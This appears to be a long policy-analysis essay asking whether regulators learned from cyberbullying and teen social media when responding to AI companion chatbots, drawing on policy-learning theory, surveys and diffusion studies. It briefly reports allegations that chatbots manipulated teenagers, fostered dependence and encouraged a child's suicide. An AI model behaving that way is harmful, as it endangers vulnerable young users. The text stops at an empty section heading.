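# Do Regulators Learn? Cyberbullying, Teen Social Media and AI Companions Compared

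## What policy learning is, and the three episodes compared

Since the mid-2000s, concern about young people online has come in three waves, first over cyberbullying on early social networks and phones, then over teenagers' use of social media, and then over AI companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and sustain a relationship with the user over time. Each wave became a harm episode, a period in which injuries blamed on one technology draw sustained public attention and an official response. Often the same institutions responded. In the United States, state legislatures, state attorneys general and Congress have faced all three. Political scientists use the term policy learning for cases where experience with one problem changes how officials handle the next, and they have argued since the 1970s over how to recognise it.

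In *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, Associated Press reporters Huamani and Ortutay (2026) raised a popular version of this question by asking whether AI safety would be different. The article appeared in October 2026, a few months after Meta, the owner of Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement with US states. Their main evidence of improvement is that OpenAI introduced teen accounts sooner than Meta did. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and launched teen accounts there in 2024. OpenAI introduced them in August 2026, about four years after it launched ChatGPT, and barred romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. Huamani and Ortutay tentatively suggest that scrutiny of social media may have pushed AI companies to act sooner.

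That comparison concerns companies, and it starts from a corporate purchase in one case and a product launch in the other, so it is weak evidence about officials. The two reporters are less encouraging about Congress. They write that social media legislation has "meandered" and that AI bills on youth privacy, chatbot interactions and toys have cleared Senate subcommittees but are still far from becoming law. States are moving faster, possibly because they learned from the last episode, or only because they have had practice at passing laws.

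### What counts as learning

In *Policy paradigms, social learning and the state*, the political scientist Peter Hall (1990) gave one of the standard definitions of policy learning. He called it a "deliberate attempt" to change a policy's goals or means in response to experience and new information, and took a resulting change of policy as the sign of it. Dunlop and Radaelli, in *The lessons of policy learning*, define it more broadly as the updating of beliefs through experience, analysis or dealings with other people. The difference matters when an agency concludes that a rule is useless but lacks the votes to replace it. The agency has learned under the broader definition, while under Hall's there is no sign yet that it has. *Policy learning and policy change* (Bakır, 2017), a survey of later work, cites another scholar who made the same point and added that officials can also use what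 they learn to defend the status quo.

A workable definition that draws on each of these is that policy learning is a change in what officials believe or do about a problem, caused by experience or evidence. The causal condition is the hardest to meet. A legislature that reverses course because a different party won the election has changed its policy but has not necessarily learned anything.

*Policy Learning and Failure* (May, 1992) separates instrumental, social and political learning. Instrumental learning is about which tools work. Suppose a town council faces repeated crashes at one junction. It finds that its warning signs have made no difference, sees that a roundabout in the next town cut collisions, and builds one. Social learning is coming to see that the problem or the goal was misunderstood. The council would learn in this way if it decided that careless drivers were never the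 main trouble, and that the road should not carry through traffic past a school at all. Political learning is about how to get a measure adopted, whether or not the measure works. A councillor might notice, for example, that road safety motions pass in the week after a crash and fail in any other week.

Political learning complicates any judgement about speed. Legislators who have passed many child safety laws will get better at passing them, so they will respond faster even if they have learned nothing more about protecting children. Seven years later, May (1999), in *Fostering Policy Learning*, still described policy learning as an "elusive concept" for scholars and in practice.

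Hall sorts learning by how deep the policy change goes. With old-age pensions, for example, the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the pension is the tool, and the level of benefit is its setting. Raising the benefit after a year of high prices is a first-order change because it alters only the setting. Replacing part of the pension with a rent subsidy would be a second-order change because it alters the tool. A third-order change would alter the goal, as when a government stops trying to relieve poverty in old age and tries instead to keep people in work for longer. In British economic policy between 1970 and 1989, Hall found frequent first- and second-order changes but only one third-order change, the move from Keynesian to monetarist management.

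The scheme applies easily to protecting children online. Raising a minimum age from 13 to 16 changes a setting. Replacing a tick-box declaration of age with an estimate from a photo of the user's face changes the tool. A government changes the goal when it stops trying to keep children off a product and instead requires the company to make it safe for them. Hall warns that years of adjusting settings and tools do not amount to rethinking goals. People with rival views of a problem often cannot agree on which data would settle it, so politicians choose whom to believe, usually after a series of visible failures.

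Bennett and Howlett (1992), in *The lessons of learning*, reviewed five competing theories of policy learning and found no agreement on who learns. They proposed asking, of any claimed case, who learned, what they learned, and to what effect. In schools, for example, the answers can vary. If a head teacher discovers that complaints about bullying get lost between members of staff and appoints one person to receive them, an official has learned about procedure and the organisation changes. If several heads in the same district adopt the phone lockers that worked at a neighbouring school, a network of practitioners has learned about an instrument and their programme changes. Over a longer period, teachers, parents and psychologists may stop regarding bullying as a normal part of growing up. Bennett and Howlett call a change of ideas on that scale a paradigm shift.

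Who learns matters here because the people who best remember earlier episodes may be outside government. Legislators retire and attorneys general run for other offices, while bereaved parents stay involved. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (2026) describes how, at congressional hearings and in state legislatures, parents who blame social media for harm to their children are joining forces with parents who blame chatbots.

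Dunlop and Radaelli argue that learning is often an unintended by-product of other activities, such as bargaining or complying with rules. A new employee, for example, finds out by trial which rules the manager enforces. When an attorney general settles with a platform, the attorney general learns what the company will concede, and the company learns what the attorney general will check. These lessons may do little to help teenagers. Dunlop and Radaelli add that officials can also learn the wrong lesson, for instance when a group of experts unites to defend a mistaken view.

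Bennett and Howlett summarise two older ideas that bear directly on the reuse of rules. Hugh Heclo, whose 1974 study of British and Swedish social policy shaped much of this literature, thought that most everyday policy-making resembles a conditioned reflex, in which officials deal with a new problem by analogy to a policy they already have. Less often, they study and criticise the earlier policy before acting. Richard Rose, writing about programmes that governments borrow from each other, held that straight copying happens only where conditions in the two places are virtually identical. Elsewhere the borrower has to adapt the programme. Rose had cities and countries in mind, but whether a rule written for social media can be applied unchanged to chatbots also depends on how alike the episodes are.

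### The three episodes

The cyberbullying episode ran from around 2006 into the early 2010s. It involved instant messaging, mobile phones and social networks such as MySpace, and the harm was harassment and humiliation by other people, usually of about the same age. The defining US case was that of Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri who took her own life in October 2006 after receiving cruel messages from a MySpace account under a false name. State legislatures responded by creating harassment offences and requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies, while attorneys general sought safety promises from the networks. Officials mostly treated the platform as the place where one person hurt another. The harm continued after public attention faded. Kristin Bride, whom Huamani and Ortutay interviewed for their 2026 article, lost her son Carson after severe cyberbullying on Snapchat and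 now campaigns for social media reform.

Concern about teenagers and social media grew through the 2010s, and official action sped up after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, made public the company's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls. This time critics faulted the product itself. Institute for Family Studies' *AI Needs Child-Safety Guardrails Now* (2026), an opinion piece written during the Los Angeles trials over social media addiction, blames the design of Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and similar platforms for compulsive use, lost sleep, eating disorders, depression and suicidal thoughts. It treats as settled many claims that the companies were contesting in court. The response has been largely litigation, along with age limits on access. By September 2026, the companies were paying huge sums and facing thousands of lawsuits while governments around the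 world worked to curb minors' access, according to *Ex-Google safety chief warns AI could harm children more than social media* (Cai, 2026).

The companion chatbot episode dates from 2024, when a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. Some companion chatbots, such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, are apps built for talking with an invented character. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that people use as companions. According to *Regulating AI Companions*, a digest of legal scholarship in The Regulatory Review, companion chatbots can simulate friendship, romance and therapy. Their promised benefits include less loneliness and conversation without judgement. The feared harms are emotional dependence, manipulation, loss of privacy and unsafe mental health advice, and some parents say that a chatbot encouraged their child's suicide. Jonathan Haidt, the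 social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, told the Associated Press that two chief worries are the attachments children form with chatbots and the habit of relying on chatbots to think.

Companies reacted early in this episode. Axios' *AI is changing childhood. The guardrails aren't ready* (2025) lists parental controls from OpenAI in the autumn of 2025 and Character.AI's decision that October to end open-ended chats for users under 18. Legislators followed with many bills, mostly in the states. Scholars differ on what kind of thing these legislators are regulating. In work collected by The Regulatory Review, one would have courts apply product liability law, another would have the Food and Drug Administration treat therapy chatbots as medical devices, and a third would borrow from family law because users experience the chatbot as a relationship.

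Estimates of how many young people use companion chatbots depend heavily on the definition. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) is the source of the figure campaigners quote most, and *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from CSBA, California's school boards association, gives the breakdown. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked American teenagers what they used chatbots for and found much lower numbers. Two newer surveys include children as young as nine. One is *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes the other, a survey of students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity.

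| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 US teens aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | "AI companions", including general chatbots used that way | 72% had ever used one; 52% did so at least a few times a month; 13% daily |
| Pew Research Center | US teens aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Chatbots, by purpose | 64% had used one for any purpose; 16% for casual conversation; 12% for emotional support or advice |
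| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 young Americans aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Chatbots and companions together | 65% had ever used one in their free time; 77% of teens; nearly half of those aged 9–12 |
| JED Foundation, in NPR | 5,500 US students aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Any chatbot, and use when distressed | 90% had used one; nearly two-thirds used it both for schoolwork and for company or in distress |

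Differences in wording can explain the gap between Common Sense Media's 72% and Pew's 12%. Growth over time cannot, since Common Sense Media carried out its survey several months before Pew. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) quotes the definition that Common Sense Media gave respondents, "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which covers a great deal of ordinary chatbot use. Pew's narrower questions suggest that in late 2025 between one in eight and one in six teenagers turned to a chatbot for conversation or comfort. The JED figure from 2026 is far higher, but it combines companionship with stress over school and similar troubles, so it does not establish that the habit has spread that quickly. Legislators face the same choice when they define an AI companion, between a broad definition that covers most of the country's teenagers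 and a narrow one that covers a modest minority.

Frequent use also does not necessarily mean attachment. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 47% of teens used AI at least weekly, but only 11% of teen users said they enjoyed it "a lot". When asked for the one platform they could not live without, 4% of the young people surveyed chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teens and 66% of younger children chose YouTube. Students in the JED survey who used AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. But Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the foundation, told NPR that the data cannot show whether chatbots contribute to the distress or distressed students seek them out. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said that preliminary findings from other researchers point in both directions. In October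 2026, most of the relevant legislatures already had bills before them, but researchers had not yet established whether chatbots contribute to distress.

In all three episodes the victims are the same age, the companies overlap and suicide is the gravest allegation. People who have lived through more than one episode tend to stress the similarities. The head of the parents' group Parents Rise described them in The Star as "Same problems, just called a different technology." But the source of the injury differs. A cyberbully is a person whom a school can discipline or a prosecutor can charge. The social media cases concern feeds and features that hold a child's attention. A companion chatbot itself produces the harmful words, in private, and often for a user who went to it for help. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that a two-hour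 daily limit or a night-time curfew makes sense for a video feed but is much harder to justify for a tool that also tutors children in chemistry.

### Four rival answers

Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, represents the view that the lesson has been learned. She says the social media years taught people not to release a product to a population first and look for harm afterwards, and that "hopefully" nobody will sleepwalk into AI. Bride comes closest to the view that officials have only become faster. She welcomes legislators' efforts to grapple with AI but expects the law to lag behind the technology and children to suffer in the meantime.

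*How policymakers should, shouldn't address chatbot safety for children* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, accepts that chatbots need rules but argues that legislators are reusing tools that already failed on social media, especially age verification. The psychologist Amy Orben's account of recurring technology panics puts this criticism in a longer history. Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias also argue that officials currently cannot learn in time, because research on a technology's harms takes years and companies have changed the product before the results come in.

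## How learning can be told apart from ritual

A new law after a tragedy is weak evidence of learning, because officials would probably pass one whether or not they had learned anything. Legislators who have studied earlier cases may pass one to fill a gap in the rules, but those who have studied nothing still face grieving parents, reporters and an election, and a bill is the most visible thing they can produce. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, quotes the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda on how regularly people respond to behaviour they find threatening by proposing that "There ought to be a law" or, where one already exists, by asking for stiffer penalties. Thierer, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, prefers education and gradual adaptation to regulation,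 but one can reject that preference and still accept the prediction about legislatures.

The main alternative to learning is a ritual response, which shows concern and takes the expected form but does not depend on evidence of what works. Officials may still sincerely believe in the measure. The difference is that only officials who are learning would change course if the evidence came out the other way.

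### Reports and plans written for show

In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, the political scientist Birkland sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns and counts only one as learning. In one pattern, policy changes abruptly without a prior investigation, as when Congress passed the Patriot Act after September 11, 2001. In another, officials investigate only as a formality, which is his view of the White House report on the lessons of Hurricane Katrina. In a third, the inquiry and the policy have little to do with each other. The US government, for example, launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it established the commission on the September 11 attacks. In a fourth, a careful inquiry leads to no change because of delay, cost or political opposition, as happened with a few aviation safety investigations.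 His example of real learning is the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. After its report, NASA required much closer inspections of heat shields and took steps against the falling foam that could damage a shuttle's wings.

Birkland calls reports that officials issue without a serious inquiry "fantasy learning documents". His article *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) argues that officials produce them to prove that someone in authority has "done something". A disaster also gives people a chance to push through measures they already favour. Engineers, for example, call for spending on infrastructure. One simple check on any child safety law is therefore to compare the date of the proposal with the date of the event said to have inspired it. If the proposal is older, its sponsors did not learn it from that event. They may have learned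 it from an earlier one, though, so an old proposal is a reason to look further back, not proof of ritual. Even a completed inquiry does not prove that officials learned. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of emergency responders, concludes that identifying lessons is fairly easy and that learning them is much harder.

Birkland adapted the term from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who studied organisations' plans for disasters. The plans Clarke examined in *Mission Improbable* had no chance of succeeding but still gave the public and the organisations a sense of control. The idea came to him in Valdez, the Alaskan town where the Trans-Alaska pipeline ends. As he recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans. In one set of figures, planners assumed that all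 but 100 of 4,000 spilled barrels would evaporate, be dispersed or be recovered. Clarke would call a response successful if it recovered 20% of the oil, but he knew of no response on open water that had done so.

To get their figures, the planners took assumptions from small spills on sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them almost unchanged to a huge spill. Government officials approved the plans without demanding realistic tests, and Clarke concedes that they "may well believe" in the plans. Legislators risk the same mistake if they apply a social media rule to chatbots unchanged.

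Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a well-known example of a law that critics regard as a reflex. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025), by a barrister who lectures at Leeds Trinity University, quotes a 2008 High Court judgment that called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute". Parliament amended the Act in 1997 and 2014 but kept its ban on particular types of dog. Amending a law therefore does not by itself show that legislators reconsidered the part that critics say has failed.

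Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, tested the reflex theory by comparing dangerous dogs policies in several Western European states. They found that an event as small as one dog bite can, under certain political conditions, confront policymakers with a "forced choice". They then compared Germany and Britain more closely. A crisis may temporarily remove the usual obstacles to new policy, but institutions still shaped what each country did. The reflex theory therefore correctly describes the pressure to act but oversimplifies the result. However, different responses do not show that governments have learned. Two governments can respond differently because their constitutions differ, even if neither has examined what works. The same explanation may apply to variation between American states on chatbots.

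### Why each new technology seems to start the argument again

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a ritual that involves scientists as well as politicians. One of her examples is the American pediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Worry about radio has since practically disappeared, but people have had similar worries about comics, television, video games and social media. Orben explains this repetition as a four-stage cycle.

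In the opening stage, which she calls panic creation, a technology spreads quickly among children, adults assume that it affects all children in the same way, and commentators connect it to a trend that already troubles people, such as youth crime or depression. In the next stage, political outsourcing, politicians gain by standing up to an industry on behalf of children but leave the search for solutions to scientists. In the 1950s, for instance, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

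In the stage of wheel reinvention, researchers ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Over the years they find that the answer depends on the child and the content, and that troubled children may seek out the technology as well as suffer from it. Researchers had reached parts of this answer long ago. The Payne Fund studies of 1933 examined whether the effects of films varied with a child's age, gender and past experience. But the field has little shared theory to build such findings into, so the next researchers start again with the crude question. In the last stage, which Orben calls "no progress; new panic", a newer technology arrives before the science is useful, and pressure to regulate the old one falls.

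Two predictions follow for regulators: when they turn to chatbots, they will ignore most of what researchers found about social media, and they will lose interest in social media itself. The second prediction has not held so far. Meta settled with US states about two years after the first prominent lawsuit over a companion chatbot, and governments were still restricting minors' access to social media in the autumn of 2026. Litigation is slow, so some of this may reflect efforts that began before chatbots became the main worry.

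Orben expects genuinely harmful technologies to appear and worries that societies will miss them. Drawing on the philosopher David Collingridge, she argues that nobody knows a technology's harms while it is new, and that once the harms are plain, it is so embedded in daily life that control is slow and costly. One remedy is a "science court", in which experts and stakeholders hear the available evidence and recommend a policy before scientists agree. Other researchers would then monitor the policy continually so that officials could correct it. She also asks researchers to study a distinctive feature of a technology instead of total use, to specify which children and what period they mean, and to report the size and possible directions of an effect.

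*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025), published in *Science*, begins with the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in 2017. A coroner attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content" while scientists were still debating whether such content harms people. According to a summary by the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, the paper describes a self-reinforcing loop. Companies underfund safety research, which leaves the job to independent scientists who lack money and data. Strong causal evidence then arrives too late, governments find it harder to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for research.

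Orben and Matias's proposals mostly aim to shorten the wait. Public registries would collect reports of harm, much as crash reporting programmes do for cars. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* develops the same idea of public reporting as an early warning system. Orben and Matias would also have scientists test safer designs while still investigating the harm. Under "minimum viable evidence", panels of experts or affected people would decide how much evidence is enough to begin such tests, and would require less if a company obstructs research. They also want an independent body to rank products by potential harm, as happens with chemicals, so that safer ones gain a market advantage.

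These ideas fit chatbots fairly well, because the products change every few weeks. Reports to registries rise with publicity and cannot show whether a chatbot caused a user's distress, so registries are better suited to helping researchers decide where to look. The lower evidence threshold is also easier to defend than it first appears, because minimum viable evidence lowers the bar for testing a remedy. That is a smaller step than restricting a product until its maker proves it safe, as the precautionary principle requires. Orben had called that principle "very extreme" in 2020.

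### How far one observation should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a precise way to decide how much an observation tells us. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence, then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the probability one gave hypothesis H before seeing evidence E. The evidence changes that probability only to the extent that E is more likely when H is true than when H is false.

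Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 0.60 chance that pop-up warnings reduce online bullying, and a trial then finds no reduction. Trials can miss real effects, so suppose the probability of this result is 0.2 if the warnings work and 0.8 if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the regulator's belief should fall to (0.2 × 0.60) / (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.40), or about 0.27. A second, independent failure with the same probabilities would lower it to about 0.09. A regulator who still held a belief of 0.60 after both trials would have learned nothing from them. However, one who began at 0.95 could reasonably remain at 0.83 after a single failure, so keeping a tool for a while after a failed trial does not prove stubbornness.

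The same rule applies to judging whether the officials are learning or performing a ritual. An undecided observer starts with a probability of 0.50 for each. The numbers in this table are also invented.

| Observation | Probability if officials learned | Probability if they performed a ritual | Ratio | Belief in learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They passed a law quickly | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
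| They dropped a tool that had failed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.86 |
| They kept a tool that had failed | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.31 |

A quick law is weak evidence of learning, because officials who learn and officials performing a ritual would both probably pass one. Dropping a failed tool is much stronger evidence, since a ritual does not require anyone to check whether the tool worked. The ratio between the probabilities that each kind of official would take an action matters more than either probability alone. Officials who learn will often fail to drop a bad tool, for lack of votes or time, but seeing one dropped is still informative because officials performing a ritual would so rarely do it.

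The ratio also depends on circumstances. If a court has forbidden the tool, officials would have to give it up even if they still believed in it. The probability under ritual might then be 0.50 instead of 0.10, and the belief in learning would rise only to about 0.55. One can multiply the ratios for several observations only if the observations are independent. A single court ruling may cause legislators to drop a tool, rewrite a definition and commission a study, and counting those as three separate signs of learning would overstate the evidence.

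### When one state copies another

Political scientists face a similar problem when they study how a policy spreads from one government to others. American states may adopt the same chatbot rule because the earliest adopters got good results, or because California, a prominent state, adopted it. Competition and pressure from a higher level of government can also spread a policy. Counting adoptions cannot separate these explanations, because adoptions would rise over time under any of them. Researchers therefore measure how the policy performed in each place and check whether later adopters followed the places where it did well, which suggests learning, or followed prominent states regardless of results, which suggests imitation.

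*States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) applied this test to changes that states made to the Children's Health Insurance Program, a public insurance scheme for children, between 1998 and 2001. Volden compared pairs of states in each year to see whether one had moved its policy closer to the other's. States were more likely to imitate states with successful policies than those with failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that reduced costs, and it mattered more to legislatures than to administrative agencies. These findings give some hope that legislatures learn, but unlike insuring children, preventing emotional dependence on a chatbot does not yet have a measurable result.

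Governments can also learn whether a policy wins elections, which would look like learning whether it works in Volden's data only if good policy were also popular. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, separated the two by studying cuts to unemployment benefits in wealthy countries. Right-wing governments responded more to how the cuts had affected other governments' election results, and left-wing governments responded more to their effects on policy outcomes. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) makes the same distinction for American legislators. A child safety bill that passes almost unanimously is an immediate political success, but it takes years to find out whether it protects children. States that copy it before then can have learned only that it is popular or that it can pass.

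Another difficulty is that scholars measure success in very different ways, according to Vagionaki and Trein's review, *Learning in Political Analysis*. *Learning From Others* (Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet, 2009) studied the spread of hospital financing reforms and used an objective result, the change in health spending after a reform. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden's 2008 study of tobacco control in American cities and states used the proportion of a state's population already covered by a policy. Coverage shows how much experience is available to learn from, but a rule can cover millions of people and still fail. Vagionaki and Trein conclude that there is no established standard for telling learning from mimicry, and suggest finding out whether decision makers truly intended to learn.

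*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008) compares governments that learn only from their own experiments with governments that also learn from each other's. The two produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. With chatbots, dozens of legislatures read the same news about the same deaths, so similar bills in the same year are no evidence that any of them studied the others. Shared wording is better evidence of contact, though a lobbyist's model bill would also produce it.

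### What officials do with evidence when they have it

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers know exactly what evidence the officials received. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with a "nudge unit", a team that applies behavioural science to government. Most of the trials compared different versions of a letter or email, for example to persuade people to pay overdue fines. Conditions for learning were nearly ideal because the changes were cheap, the cities had helped to design them, and the team sent each city a short report of the results. From 2021 the researchers contacted every department involved to ask whether it had used any tested version since its trial.

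The cities had adopted the tested version after 27% of the trials. The strength of the results made little difference. Cities adopted 25% of the versions with a zero or negative effect, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a clear positive effect. Adoption was therefore only 1.2 times as likely after a clear success as after an apparent failure. An outsider who saw a city adopt a letter would learn almost nothing about whether the letter had worked. The sample is too small to rule out a somewhat larger difference, and some adoptions of apparent failures may have been sensible, for instance when the new wording was plainly clearer.

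Whether the city already sent the letter mattered far more. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time when the trial had modified an existing letter, but 12% of the time when the letter was new. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute most of this gap to organisational inertia, because an office can easily reword a letter that goes out every month, while a new one needs somebody to send it again. Forgetting does not seem to be the problem, since 14 of the 15 staff who reported remembering a trial's results recalled them correctly. Officials in cities that had ignored a promising result said it would have helped most if their leaders had made it a priority. As a result, the cities obtained about a third of the improvement available to them.

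Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found more hopeful evidence in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. In one experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the findings of a real study. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw the findings moved their estimates towards them on average, though about a quarter made no change. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, as good statisticians would.

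The other experiment, which measured action, began with 1,818 mayors due to attend a convention in 2016. Researchers invited a random group of them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came. The presenter described trials in which the letters had worked. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the comparison group were using such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were as likely to act as those who could, which is some evidence against a purely electoral motive.

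The Brazilian mayors heard about a cheap policy that worked. Neither experiment tested whether politicians would abandon a popular measure after hearing that it had failed, which is the harder test for child safety law. DellaVigna and colleagues re-analysed the Brazilian data and found that the evidence had more effect in places that already sent some kind of reminder. Officials can evidently learn from research, but they act on it most readily when it fits something they already do. A legislature will therefore probably find it easier to improve an age check than to replace age checks with a different approach.

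### Seven indicators of learning

The table lists seven observations that would be much more likely if officials had learned than if they had performed a ritual. Each can also have other causes, so the last column gives the one to rule out first.

| Indicator | What would count | How it could arise without learning |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis changed | Officials came to a new view of the cause, such as a product's design instead of a bully's conduct, and rewrote the rules to match | The new technology has no human bully to blame |
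| Legislators dropped failed tools | New bills leave out a tool that performed badly, and sponsors cite its record | Companies lobbied against it or a court forbade it |
| Drafting answered court losses | New wording removes a specific defect that a judge identified | Lawyers wanted a law that survives, whether or not it helps children |
| Legislators built in evidence gathering | The law provides for data, a review and the money to carry it out | Legislators ordered a report that nobody will use |
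| Results led to amendment or repeal | Officials changed an existing rule after seeing its effects | A new majority disliked the rule anyway |
| Rules reached the next technology | Drafters described a risk broadly enough that the rule already covered the next product | Vague wording happened to cover it |
| Officials measured outcomes | Someone compared children's lives before and after the rule | An agency counted fines or deleted accounts and called them results |

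The indicators differ in strength and some depend on others, so adding them up into a score would be a mistake. The two strongest are dropping a failed tool and amending a rule because of its results. Both require officials to admit that something did not work, and a politician who only wants to look concerned has little reason to do that. A changed diagnosis can matter more than either, since it can alter the whole approach. But it is easier to fake in a speech than in the text of a law, so it should be judged by who has duties under the law and what those duties are.

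American states often revise child safety laws after losing in court, because companies often challenge new statutes on free speech grounds. A revision shows that the drafters read the judgment, but whether it shows more depends on the judge's reasons. A ruling that the state produced no evidence of harm gives it a reason to collect some, while an objection to a vague definition gives it a reason only to tighten the wording, and the new law may protect children no better than the old one would have.

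Gathering evidence is different from measuring outcomes, because legislators can require data that nobody analyses. Measuring an outcome also requires a baseline from before the rule starts. A regulator that begins counting a year after an age limit takes effect can report how many teenagers still have accounts, but not how many gave them up. The outcome should also be close to the harm. Sleep, harassment and self-harm are closer to it than the number of accounts a company removes, although removals are easier to count. Australia is attempting the more difficult kind of measurement in its evaluation of its minimum age for social media.

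Speed should be recorded separately from the seven, as response lag, which is the time between a specified first event, such as a death or a lawsuit, and a specified official act, such as a law taking effect. The lag can shorten without any better understanding of the problem, because legislators have practice at passing such laws, have a bill left over from last time, or face a louder press. A fast response is valuable only if the measure works.

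### When the lesson itself may be wrong

Officials could show all seven signs and still act on a false belief. The signs measure whether officials respond to evidence, and researchers disagree about what the evidence on social media shows. If social media did little to cause the rise in teenage distress, a legislature that carefully applied the lessons it drew from social media to chatbots would be repeating a mistake. Legislatures that waited for better studies allowed the harm to continue if social media was a major cause.

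After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, from the newsletter founded by Jonathan Haidt, sets out seven lines of evidence of harm, including testimony from parents, teachers and clinicians. They see changes in a child's sleep and mood that a questionnaire may miss. The article cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44% of parents identified social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. But parents in the 1930s were just as alarmed about radio, so testimony is not enough without the other lines of evidence.

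In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) criticise the quality of existing research on internet technologies and young people's mental health, and argue that researchers should correct its recurring shortcomings before a wave of similar studies on AI appears. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), who include Orben, report that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find effects that are small, conflicting or absent. Reviewers often trust the trials more and conclude that the concern is overstated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not think the trials settle the question and call the research inconclusive.

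That caution is reasonable. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that in a typical trial, researchers ask one person to quit while her friends carry on. She may feel left out and no happier, even if the whole class would be better off without the app. Critics of social media worry mostly about its effect on the whole group, which such a trial does not measure.

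Statistics that look small can also hide a serious risk to heavy users, according to *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks*. Suppose 5% of teenagers are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of other teenagers. The heavy users have twice the risk, yet the correlation between heavy use and depression is only about 0.07, which many researchers would dismiss as tiny. The doubled risk would still not show whether the heavy use or the depression came first.

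The argument over chatbots has begun in the same way, with less research to draw on. The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) already included AI chat applications in its review of reviews on adolescent mental health, alongside a chapter on why causal evidence is so hard to obtain. Parents who sue usually ask whether a particular chatbot contributed to a particular death, which is a narrower question than researchers ask. A court can examine the evidence and reach an answer, as the coroner did for Molly Russell, even if nobody knows whether chatbots raise or lower distress among teenagers in general. Legislators need evidence about the general effect if they want to restrict access for everyone under a certain age, but they need less of it to prohibit chatbots from encouraging suicide, because few people would defend that behaviour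 whatever its average effect.

Age limits could supply some of the missing evidence. A national minimum age changes the habits of a whole peer group at once, which is closer to what critics propose than any trial in which one girl quits. To learn from it, officials would need baseline data and a comparison with similar teenagers elsewhere, since much else changes in a country over the same years.

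## Cyberbullying laws after the death of Megan Meier

Cyberbullying laws are old enough that courts have ruled on them and economists have measured some of their effects. This episode therefore shows better than the other two what officials do once results are available.

### From a hoax to a new crime

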